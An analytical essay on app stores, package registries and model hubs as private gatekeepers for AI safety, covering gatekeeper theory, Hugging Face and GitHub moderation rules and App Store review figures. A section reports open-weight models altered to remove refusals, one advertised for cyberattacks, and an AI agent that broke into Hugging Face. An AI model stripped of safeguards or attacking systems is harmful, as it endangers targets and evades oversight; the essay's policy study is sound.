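# Model hubs and app marketplaces as private gatekeepers for AI safety

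## How distribution platforms came to police software, and when that can work

Distribution platforms are services where people get software or AI models that someone else made. The most familiar are app stores for phones, chiefly Apple's App Store and Google Play. Programmers get reusable code from public package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Model hubs, such as Hugging Face, Civitai and ModelScope, are sites where users upload and download AI models.

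The companies behind these services make only a small part of what they distribute, but they can refuse to carry an item, and most people never look beyond their usual source of software. Legal scholars call such a company a gatekeeper, meaning a private party that can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Governments relied on gatekeepers long before the internet. Whether stores and hubs could enforce safety rules for AI depends a good deal on what passes through the platform and what a determined person can do without it.

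### What each platform controls

A person who wants an app finds it in the store and, if it isn't free, pays through an account with Apple or Google. The phone's operating system downloads and installs the app and later updates it, usually without asking. To publish an app, a developer must open an account, accept a contract, upload the finished program and wait for the store to review it. Updates are reviewed too. The store's owner therefore controls hosting, search, installation and updates, and often payment.

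Package registries have less control over the software they distribute. A programmer types a one-line command with the name of a package, and a tool downloads that package and every other package it depends on, often dozens that the programmer has never heard of. Publishing is nearly as quick, since a developer opens a free account and uploads, normally without waiting for a human reviewer. The registry's operator decides who may publish under a name and which file the name leads to. It takes no payment for public packages and cannot control code already on someone's machine. It still has some leverage because software companies rebuild their products constantly, and each rebuild may download the packages again. A removal therefore reaches a great many users within hours, except those who keep their own copies.

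Model hubs distribute files of weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer uploads the file to a page on the hub with a description, and users find the page, download the file and run it on their own computers or rented ones.

Many of the uploads are variants, models that someone made by altering another model. A common way to make one is a small add-on file called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Take one matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which comes to about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

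W′ = W + BA

Here B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 16, the two matrices together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. The add-on does nothing without the base model, but anyone who has the base model can apply an add-on from any source. A file that small is also easy to repost elsewhere after a hub deletes it.

Some hubs also run models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces model hubs back to the code-sharing services SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008), and highlights that the newer sites added ways to query a model, deploy it and give it a user interface. Hugging Face calls its demonstration apps Spaces. Visitors use them in a web browser without installing anything, and most run on machines that Hugging Face provides.

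A platform that runs a model has more ways to enforce its rules than one that only stores it. A storage hub can exercise control only when someone downloads the model. An operator that runs the model can log requests, refuse some of them, or cut off an account halfway through a task. Algorithmia, a Seattle start-up founded in 2013, built its business on running models. Gorwa and Veale recount that it took a fee whenever a customer queried a third-party model it hosted. A customer who only sends queries never holds the model, and so depends on the host for every use.

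Hugging Face had to apply the distinction in the summer of 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had further trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and uploaded the result as GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it or type to it in a hosted "playground". Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model might stay up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the playground and the one-click deployment. That would have kept casual visitors from using the model but left the file available to anyone able to run it. The staff eventually blocked all access, which stopped new downloads from the site but did not remove copies that people had already made.

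The table shows these differences and each platform's approximate size. The Hugging Face numbers come from Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, a September post announcing the agreement to buy the company. The post also reports more than 18 million users. The figures for Apple, npm and PyPI are rounded and based on older public counts, so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

| | App store | Package registry | Model hub storing files | Model hub running models |
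|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | Often | No | Rarely | Often |
| Installation | Yes | Through a tool that users can redirect | No | None needed |
| Updates | Automatic | At the next fetch | Only if the user downloads again | Immediate |
| Can it stop a use under way? | Sometimes, through the phone's operating system | No | No | Yes |
| Usual way round | Sideloading, rival store | Another registry, private mirror | Mirror, direct download | Running a downloaded copy elsewhere |
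| Size | About 2 million apps (Apple) | Over 2 million packages (npm), over 500,000 (PyPI) | Over 3 million models (Hugging Face, Huang) | Over 1 million applications (Hugging Face, Huang) |

These figures count uploads, including abandoned experiments and near-duplicates. They show how much material an operator would have to check, not how much of it people use.

### Ways around the gate

Sideloading means installing an app from outside the official store. Android users have traditionally been able to do this by downloading the app's file from a website and dismissing a warning. Bypassing a package registry is even easier, because a programmer can change one line in a settings file to use another registry or a mirror, which is a copy of the original that someone else maintains. Many companies run private mirrors for speed and reliability, and these may still have packages that the public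 registry has deleted. For model weights, the alternatives include a rival hub, a mirror, a file-sharing network and the developer's own website.

Apple's iPhones are the exception because they run an app only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature, a kind of tamper-proof seal that traces back to Apple. The phone itself enforces this rule, so someone who obtains a perfect copy of a banned app still can't open it on an ordinary iPhone. Apple can also revoke a developer's certificate, which stops apps that depend on it from launching. However, developers may load their own test apps, and since 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival marketplaces there, though Apple still runs a basic check on apps distributed through them.

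Nothing comparable protects a file of weights. A copy is identical to the original and runs on hardware from many makers, using software that anyone can download. Hugging Face can refuse to serve the file, but it can't stop people from running copies on other computers.

### Kraakman's conditions

The standard account of when to enlist such intermediaries predates all of these platforms. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor chiefly profited from it. Kraakman called one important form of this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct" by refusing to cooperate. The model cases were lawyers and accountants, because a fraudulent share issue cannot go ahead without their signatures.

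Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four criteria for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper. The first is that there is serious misconduct that practical penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter. Home copying of music is an everyday example, for those who consider it serious. Mass piracy once required factories and a distribution business, which police could raid. The internet replaced them with what Zittrain calls "minor favors among friends and strangers". In 1997 Congress made it possible to prosecute people who wilfully shared copyrighted works without seeking profit, but infringement did not fall back to its earlier level because prosecutors had no matching increase in resources.

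Kraakman's next criterion is that private incentives be missing or inadequate, since compulsion is pointless where the gatekeeper already has good reason to act. Doctors, for example, can withhold a prescription and are trusted by their patients to know which drugs work, but have little reason to use this power. Darrow (2014), in *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, describes how they come to prescribe medicines with little or no therapeutic effect. The doctor does not pay for the drug, and the patient often pays only part of the price. Advice on diet and exercise takes time that the doctor may not have, whereas a prescription sends the patient home satisfied. Clear data on effectiveness are hard to find, and doctors hear from drug company sales representatives instead.

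An app store full of programs that steal bank details would lose customers, so Apple and Google have commercial reasons to look for such programs. Those reasons are much weaker when an app pleases the person who installs it but harms somebody else.

Reliability is the criterion that matters most for software. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A company's auditor comes close to meeting this standard. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) explains that American federal law requires public companies to have an independent accountant audit the financial information they file. A company can look for a different auditor, but it cannot lawfully file without one, and the replacement works under the same rules. Doctors are also less reliable gatekeepers than auditors, since patients can buy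 many medicines over the counter without seeing a doctor. In software, the market alternatives are sideloading, mirrors and rival hubs, so the maker of a locked phone is a far more reliable gatekeeper than the host of a file that anyone can copy.

Finally, the gatekeeper must be able to detect the misconduct with reasonable effort and expense. A shopkeeper selling adult magazines can check a young-looking customer's age in seconds by asking for identification. Montana's statute, which Zittrain quotes, lists acceptable documents, from a driver's licence to a draft card. The manager of a message board who receives a complaint that a post is libellous has a harder task, because judging the complaint properly would require finding out whether the post is true.

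Kraakman also recognized that gatekeeping can burden people who have done nothing wrong. An intermediary that fears liability may block too much, raise its prices or close a service. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that the traditional definition of a gatekeeper is too narrow for the internet because it treats the people subject to the gatekeeper's control only as possible wrongdoers and gives little attention to their rights, such as free expression. A private firm that takes over a regulator's work does not also take on the regulator's duties to the public. For software too, a test of whether a gatekeeper can stop misconduct reliably and cheaply does not by itself measure how often it stops the wrong people.

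### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman also distinguished between the jobs a gatekeeper might do. Bouncers refuse to deal with parties who look bad on some simple measure. Chaperones use a deep, continuing relationship with a client to monitor and influence what the client does. A more modest role is the whistleblower, who only alerts the authorities. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal of that kind, modelled on money-laundering rules. Professionals would have to report clients they suspected of wrongdoing, and reporting alone would satisfy the duty.

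A package registry can delete a malicious package, and a model hub can remove a file of weights. An app store could also supervise developers over time, because they keep returning with updates and the store keeps handling the money. A hub that runs models could supervise its users in the same way, since it can watch how their use develops. Ongoing supervision catches subtler misconduct than removal does, but it costs more and requires someone who understands what they are watching.

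A close relationship can also spoil a gatekeeper's judgement. Laby separates gatekeepers who are supposed to be independent of the client, such as auditors, from those whose job is to advance the client's ends, such as lawyers, and draws on social psychology to argue that unconscious bias makes the second group worse monitors. Platforms fit neither type well. A store does not work for the developer, but it may earn a share of the developer's sales. Platforms also often have more power than the developers they police, the reverse of a law firm's position with its client. Van Loo (2019), in *The New Gatekeepers*, points out that the largest businesses now police other businesses by public mandate, as Facebook does when it monitors the privacy safeguards of app developers. A small developer who loses access to such a company has few other places to go, and the loss barely affects the company.

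### From message boards to automatic updates

Zittrain traces Kraakman's idea onto the internet, starting with two American libel cases. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as something like a bookseller and found it not liable, because it passed material along and had no reason to know of the libel. The court believed that CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded, but according to Zittrain, uploaded files waited in a preview area until CompuServe's staff or contractors decided whether to release them, an early form of app store review. Four years later a New York court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher because it advertised itself as family-friendly and screened its message boards, which left it more exposed to liability than CompuServe.

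Congress removed that penalty in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act says that an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, which left services free to delete as much or as little as they liked. Congress set a different rule for copyright in 1998, because the industry had more political weight. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host keeps its protection from liability if it promptly removes infringing material once the owner complains, so hosts came to police content on a complainant's word.

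Complainants soon misused the takedown process created by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. When internal emails about flaws in Diebold's voting machines leaked, the company sent takedown notices to the sites that hosted them, and Swarthmore College made its students remove their copies. The students sued, and Diebold paid $125,000 for knowingly misrepresenting its claim. Enforcement could also be too weak. The Act required services to have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, yet AOL had apparently never terminated a subscriber for infringement, and a user banned by a free web host could open another account.

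All of this depended on somebody hosting the material. Napster, founded in 1999, left the music files on its users' own computers and kept only an index of them on a central server. Record companies could still attack that index in court, but Napster's successors had none. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing program needed no central server, holding that a company that promotes a product for infringement is liable for the infringement that results. Grokster closed, but its program kept working on every computer that had it. Zittrain observes that the only practical change was that users could no longer send their friends to Grokster's website for a copy. Near-identical programs were available elsewhere, and anonymous amateurs with no business to lose could always write more.

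Zittrain expected the next dispute to be over the software itself. By 2006 many programs stayed in contact with their makers to receive updates, and security software could already disable other programs on the same computer. A regulator could therefore order a program's maker, or the maker of the operating system, to change or disable software that people already had. Zittrain thought this was a bad idea even when it was easy to do. Users might abandon programs that updated themselves once they saw governments using the updates for control, and such a powerful tool would allow a brief panic to produce lasting restrictions.

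Apple opened its App Store two years later, controlling which apps the store offered and keeping a permanent connection to the phones that ran them. According to Zittrain, American courts and legislators had generally added duties only where an intermediary was already monitoring, or could monitor, for its own purposes. By that standard, app stores and hubs that run models on their own machines are natural places to add duties. Downloaded model weights are much closer to Grokster's program. They need no server and receive no updates unless the user fetches them, and the hub that supplied them cannot switch them off.

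## Writing rules for AI models

A model hub cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded, so its most important decision is whether to offer the file. It needs a written rule to decide this consistently. The first hubs borrowed from the rules that websites had spent two decades writing for pictures, videos and posts, but the borrowed rules fit AI models badly.

### Content and tool

Gorwa and Veale argue that rules for AI models are hard to write because a model both contains content and works as an open-ended tool. The content comes from training, and researchers can look for it by typing the opening of a passage from the training data and seeing whether the model continues with the same words. Such tests showed that GPT-J, the open language model from which Kilcher made GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. A model can also produce things that were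 not in its training data in that form, such as a song in the voice of somebody who never sang it, or a biography pieced together from posts on several websites.

Memorised material is an easier case than reconstructed material. If a model readily recites a banned text, hosting the model is much like hosting the text in a compressed file, and few people would argue that compression changes what a site is hosting. Reconstructed material doesn't exist until someone asks the model for it, so a moderator has nothing to look up.

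During the GPT-4chan dispute, an anonymous user objected to the company's decision, arguing that "a model is a tool". The same hate-speech generator could help a researcher build a filter and help a harasser fill a forum with hate speech. A model can also do harm on a larger scale than a post, because someone can connect it to an automated system that produces hateful images without end. Models are also harder to review. A moderator can see all of a picture by opening it, but has to run a model to learn what it does, because a file of weights shows only numbers. Even then, the moderator learns only how the model answers the prompts they thought to try.

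GitHub faced this problem in 2019 with DeepNude, a program that made women in photographs appear undressed. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other people posted copies and a reconstruction of its model. GitHub removed these, citing its ban on sexually obscene content. The rule at the time prohibited posting pornography, and the files contained none. Most people would approve of the result, but banning a tool because of its worst possible output would also ban any general image generator that can draw a naked body.

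For a few extreme kinds of material, the law already treats a tool that can produce the content as if it were the content. British law on indecent images of children covers data "capable of conversion" into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would meet that description. Outside those areas, hubs have mostly had to write their own rules.

### How Hugging Face's rules grew

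Hugging Face opened its model hub without public terms of service or a content policy. Its first terms, dated 31 May 2021, barred misleading or unlawful content. They also let the company remove anything "at our sole discretion", but gave staff no guidance on how to use that power.

GPT-4chan arrived a year later. Kilcher had already used the model to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 times on 4chan. On Hugging Face, a graduate student tried the demonstration four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Staff looked for a licence or access procedure that would restrict the model to research before they abandoned Delangue's compromise and blocked the model. They told users they couldn't find one that would ensure this.

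The company published its first detailed policy that August. It divided uploads into "human" content, such as comments, and "technical" content, meaning models and datasets. The policy set clear guidelines for comments but no standard for judging models, the kind of upload that had caused the trouble. For models, the company invited public discussion and feedback.

In June 2023 Hugging Face dropped the distinction and applied one list to everything. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that AI systems need deeper analysis than static content to foresee their harms. It makes consent a core value, both for what users see and for how models represent people. Staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness comes with "less risk control".

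By August 2023 the list had eighteen entries, ranging from weapons development and sexual content involving minors to spam and plagiarism. Gorwa and Veale noticed that the entries used different criteria. Some concerned purpose, with words such as "designed" and "created for", while others concerned results, such as content that "harms others". Many used the word "promotes", which could refer to either.

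Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' archive page, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, records no change to it up to 21 October 2026. The two clauses most relevant to hacking tools, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The second clause suits a virus, which spreads by itself, but it is hard to apply to a language model. A model does nothing until somebody types a request, and most capable models will write malicious code if the request is cleverly disguised.

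Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* define "content" to include code and applications, so the content rules apply to tools, but the definition doesn't help a moderator judge a tool. The company has kept some of its original freedom to handle cases that the list misses. The clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets it moderate other material as machine learning advances, again with consent as the guiding value. Uploaders also have a duty, which ConductAtlas connects with users in Australia, to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, whatever its maker intended.

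### Four tests and their weak points

A hub can base a rule on what the maker intended, how the page advertises the model, what the model can do, or what people have done with it. Gorwa and Veale discuss three of these and compare them to legal standards. A rule about intended use resembles a requirement of intent, a rule about actual misuse resembles a requirement of knowledge, and a rule about potential use resembles strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Advertising is usually evidence of intention, but it deserves separate treatment because a moderator can read a page without guessing what its author was thinking.

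A moderator would judge intention by examining the documentation, the choice of training data and anything the maker has said elsewhere. Someone who tunes an image model on forty photographs of a former partner, for example, is unlikely to be doing research. Makers usually try to avoid blame by adding a disclaimer. The makers of one popular face-swapping tool on GitHub wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content" or any "unethical" purpose. Some of them also created anonymous accounts to contribute to it, which is unusual on a site where programmers build their reputations through public work, and Gorwa and Veale infer that they knew how people would use the tool.

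How a tool is advertised is easier to check. GitHub's rule for AI tools bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" three uses: making sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub lists the evidence its moderators may weigh, including how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give users. When the company consulted users about its approach, a GitHub employee told them that general-purpose image generators would be unaffected. The same employee mentioned tools made for disinformation as a target, but the current rule does not list disinformation.

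An uploader can escape an advertising test by changing the model's name. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a model for generating videos of a young actress. It had a file name that gave no hint of pornography, but it was stored in a directory full of models clearly meant for pornographic use. A filter that reads only file names would miss it, but a moderator who follows GitHub's approach and looks at the surroundings would probably catch it. This review takes longer, and an uploader can still defeat it by keeping the page plain and advertising the model in a private chat group.

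A capability test judges a model by what it can produce, whatever anyone says about it. The moderator, or an automated program, runs the model on a set of prompts and scores the answers. This makes disclaimers useless, but it requires computing power and someone who can recognize a dangerous answer. Makers can hide a capability behind a code word that the tester won't guess, as some users of Civitai, a hub for image models, have done with the likenesses of real people. They can also split a capability between models. Civitai has hosted models that produce pornography and models that reproduce a celebrity's face, and a user who combines the two can make images that the site forbids. The test also flags too many models, because a capable general model can do many harmful things. The European Union's similar test considers both what output is foreseeable and whether the maker's safeguards are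 reasonable.

The remaining test is actual misuse, so a moderator who relies on it can act only after somebody has been hurt. The moderator needs evidence of harm, such as a victim's complaint or a police report, and something that connects the harm to one model. That connection is often missing, because a fake photograph isn't labelled with the model that made it. GPT-4chan was an exception because Kilcher had published a video about what it did. A hub that runs models can observe misuse directly, and in November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to images that users generated on its site. But one user had already responded to the site's tightening rules by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a personal list of favourites to use offline.

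### Licences as a fifth ground

Hubs can also remove a model that breaches the licence of the model it was made from. Hugging Face has promoted a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which withdraw permission from anyone who uses the model for certain purposes. These include predicting criminality, predicting people's health in order to price insurance, and producing realistic depictions of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. Use of these licences spread quickly at first, from 0.54 per cent of Hugging Face repositories in late September 2022 to 9.81 per cent four months later.

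Licence conditions are convenient for a hub because it already removes material that infringes copyright, and a licence breach looks similar. But to confirm a breach, a moderator has to find out which models went into the variant, read each licence and decide whether the variant or its use breaks a condition. Deciding whether a generated nude is "realistic" is harder than deciding whether someone copied a photograph. Uploaders can also avoid the conditions by starting from a model whose licence restricts nothing.

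Licences also let people outside the hub write its rules. Hugging Face accepts any licence that an uploader attaches, including home-made ones, and it relied on a clause against political activity, written by a software developer, to remove a model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. Gorwa and Veale conclude that when the hub has to enforce them, licences are just a more expensive, less consistent and narrower form of content moderation. The 2023 list covered violations of "an applicable License". The current clause, in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, mentions only infringement of intellectual property rights. A breach of licence can amount to infringement, so this ground for removal has probably narrowed rather than disappeared.

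### Models that no longer refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Other people can alter an open-weight model's weights so that it refuses almost nothing, then upload the result as a new variant. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in *Transformer* on 11 November, reported that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having lost their safeguards, and that many remained.

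Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. The security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 such models, with 22 million downloads in thirty days. The number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. ThreatDown relied on the publishers' own labels, so it would have missed any variant with an uninformative name, and download counts do not show how many people downloaded the models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 academic study by Sokhansanj, examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, so the practice was well established before the security press took an interest.

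In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed one variant whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other variants stayed up. Users can download one of these after accepting some conditions, and on its page the uploader boasts that it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other developers continued to offer variants expressly for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that variant and not the others.

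An advertising test would explain the October removal, but under that test the company would also have removed several of the models that stayed. The company may act on whichever pages people report, or it may apply a further criterion that it has not published. Neither users nor uploaders who want to comply can tell which.

Intent is harder to establish for the thousands of variants whose pages promise only that the model will answer. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models "designed" for breaking into computers, and Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for that. The developer of a widely used removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine", which is a fair description but doesn't establish what users want to ask it.

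A capability test has a different problem here, because it would ban too many models. Stokel-Walker cites September research in which the AI company Anthropic found that a leading open-weight model could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Removing the safeguards changed which requests the model complied with, but it could already write the attacks. A hub that banned models with this skill would have to ban the original release too, along with most other strong open-weight models.

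Under an actual-use test, Hugging Face could act only after investigators had traced an attack to a particular variant. A licence test would depend entirely on the original developer's terms. Hugging Face could avoid both problems by banning the removal of safeguards outright. The ban would be easy to enforce as long as uploaders advertised the removal, but harder if they stopped.

It would also take the models away from people who have good reasons to use them. Someone who tests a company's defences needs a model that will discuss how an attack works, and someone studying why models refuse needs examples of models that don't. The developer of the removal tool claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Transformer article. The developer has an interest in that claim, and nobody has published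 the usage data that would confirm it. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is critical of Hugging Face, also accepts that unrestricted models are useful to professionals investigating vulnerabilities.

Defenders found an unusually good example in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that safeguards on American models hampered the company's response, so it used a Chinese open model instead. In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the episode a clear example of how open models "make cyber defense easier". The episode shows that refusals can obstruct a security team during an emergency, but it is stronger evidence for keeping open-weight models available than for offering anyone one that never refuses.

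The critics mostly accept that the models have uses. Woodward says a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but objects to making the finished product available to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and adds that nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to establish how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". Arditi reportedly wants researchers to look for a way for people to customise a model without removing nearly every restriction.

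Woodward's point about distribution is the most useful one for a hub, because hubs control distribution. How much removing a model helps depends on how many would-be attackers can use a finished model but could not make one, and there is no good measurement of that number.

### GitHub's attempt to separate research from attacks

This argument arose in computer security before it arose over AI models. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Researchers publish exploits so that others can test whether their systems are vulnerable, but criminals can copy them too. GitHub hosts Metasploit, a well-known toolkit that collects exploits for professional testers. It includes exploits that were reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and then used in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that did costly damage around the world.

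In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration code for four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but Microsoft had issued a fix, and researchers normally consider it acceptable to publish after that. Because Microsoft owned GitHub, many researchers suspected GitHub of protecting its parent company's product. GitHub then circulated a draft rule to remove tools "in support of ongoing and active attacks". Security researchers objected because almost any good exploit could support an attack somewhere, and GitHub adopted a narrower version after the consultation.

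Under its current rule, GitHub expressly permits dual-use material, which has both defensive and criminal uses, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It forbids using the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", which include downtime and loss of data. Its examples of such use are delivering malicious programs from GitHub's servers and using the site to control machines that an attacker has taken over. GitHub adds in its general policies that the ban applies where the material had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose" before the abuse.

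When criminals abuse a research project on a very large scale, GitHub usually starts by putting the files behind a login. This interrupts malware that fetches the files automatically but still lets researchers sign in and read them. GitHub removes files fully only as a last resort. It tries to contact the project's owner, keeps restrictions temporary where it can and offers an appeal. It is stricter with its package registry, npm, because people go there to install and run code, not to study it. GitHub could therefore allow a piece of malware as a research sample on its main site but prohibit it as an npm package.

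This is the most careful of the rules discussed here because GitHub can usually tell from its traffic whether attackers are pulling a file from its servers during a campaign. A model hub could apply the same rule to Spaces and other models that it runs. But an attack that uses a downloaded variant takes place on other machines and produces no traffic that the hub could see.

The Exchange code worked against only four particular flaws, so it became less dangerous as customers installed the fix. A model that can write new exploits remains useful after any single flaw is fixed, so the argument that publication does little harm once a fix is out doesn't apply to it.

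The table applies all five grounds to invented models on a hub that forbids help with computer attacks, sexual images made without consent, and harassment. "Remove" means that the ground alone would justify a takedown on the facts given. The capability test would justify removing every model, including a mainstream chat model, while the actual-use test would justify removing only the model with known misuse.

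| Invented model | Intention | Advertising | Capability | Actual use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's general chat model. It sometimes writes working exploits; its licence has no limits on use. | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep: no known misuse | Keep |
| The same model altered to answer everything. The page offers it "for research". | Unclear: the alteration fits several purposes | Keep | Remove | Keep: no known misuse | Keep |
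| The same altered model under another name. The page promises help with break-ins. | Remove | Remove | Remove | Keep until someone traces an attack to it | Keep |
| An add-on that reproduces a private person's face. It has a bland name, sits among pornographic models and carries a licence against undisclosed realistic depictions. | Probably remove, given where it sits | Remove only if the moderator looks beyond the name | Remove, once tested with its base model | Keep until the victim finds an image and can link it to the add-on | Unclear: depends on whether users disclose that the images are synthetic |
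| A hateful-text generator that academics built to train a filter. A stranger later used it to flood a forum; the licence forbids harassment. | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove | Unclear: the stranger broke the licence, the academics did not |

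## Reviewing apps before they reach a store

Model hubs generally publish uploads first and apply their rules later, whereas Apple and Google must approve an app before anyone can install it from their stores. Review before listing is a store's best chance to stop a harmful app, because a reviewer can try the app before it has hurt anyone. But it works less well for the many AI apps that rely on functions outside the app itself.

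### One app's route through review

Suppose a small company has made an iPhone app that puts one person's face on another person's body. The company intends it for jokes among friends. To offer it in the App Store, the company first needs a developer account. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to describe themselves truthfully and keep that information current. Apple says it turned down more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025 (*The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026).

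The developer then uploads the finished program with a description, screenshots and answers to the questions that determine its age rating. Reviewers need a working login or demonstration mode, and any servers the app depends on must be running. The developer also has to describe each new feature in notes for the reviewer, and Apple rejects notes that are too general.

Apple's software scans each submission for malware, compares it with other apps to find copies and, if it is an update, flags suspicious changes. Apple says human experts review every app, and the software helps them decide where to look. In 2025 they had 9.1 million submissions to review, or about 25,000 a day.

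A developer whose app is rejected can discuss the decision with the reviewers, change the app and resubmit it, or appeal. It isn't always clear what to change. In May 2026 a developer posted *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1* on Apple's forum after Apple rejected an AI app that lets users try on clothes virtually. The developer had told users to upload only their own photos and had designed the app to use only the front-facing camera. The developer quoted Apple as objecting to "simulating outfit try-ons and styling", which was the app's whole purpose. This is only the developer's account, but it suggests that a cautious developer can fail a review that much less cautious ones pass.

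Google's process has similar stages. Before submitting, developers can run automatic checks that catch common faults, such as a broken link to a privacy policy. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and keeps rechecking apps after publication. In 2025 it added its latest generative AI models to help its human review team find malicious patterns. Unlike Apple, it doesn't say a person looks at every app.

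Apple also rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Some developers get a harmless puzzle or calculator app approved and then alter it to commit fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this that year and rejected more than 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features.

A developer who seems to be cheating can lose the whole account. The makers of an AI photo editor described such a case in another forum post, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*. In a notice dated 25 January 2026, Apple accused them of repeatedly breaking the rules to evade review. The developers checked their app and found user-uploaded templates, such as "kiss" and "hug", that might break the rules. They were waiting for a decision from Apple's App Review Board.

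### What the companies count

The Apple figures in the table come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and the Google figures from its annual safety post.

| 2025 | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | No figure given |
| Stopped before publication | 2,093,244 submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Approved after a rejection | 387,087 submissions | No figure given |
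| Apps removed | 166,899 | No figure given |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 | No figure given |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 | No figure given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | Over 80,000 |

Apple rejected 23 per cent of submissions, slightly less than the year before. The 2024 totals in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* give a rejection rate of 25 per cent, out of 7.8 million submissions. An app can be submitted more than once, so these percentages are not shares of all apps.

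Most rejections had little to do with danger. Apple cited its performance rules about 1.35 million times and its safety rules 151,159 times. The performance rules cover crashes, unfinished apps and misleading descriptions. Apple cited fraud for 90,608 removals, design for 72,271, and its rule against sexual and pornographic content for just 360. It attributes the design removals to a clear-out of outdated apps.

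Fewer than 2 per cent of appeals against removal succeeded. Apple says this is because most of the developers who appealed had lost their apps for fraud or illegality. That is plausible, but a reluctance by Apple to overrule itself would produce the same result, and the totals don't show which explanation is right. Developers in the European Union can also use a formal complaints system, but few do. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took about four days on average.

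None of these figures shows how many bad apps got through. Suppose all 151,159 of Apple's safety citations were correct and each concerned a different submission. Reviewers would have caught 99 per cent of the violations if they missed another 1,500 submissions that broke the same rules, but only about half if they missed 150,000. Apple's published numbers would be the same either way. Finding the real rate would mean thoroughly testing a random sample of approved apps, and neither company's annual figures include such a test. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports the company's numbers and adds that deceptive apps still occasionally get past Apple's reviewers.

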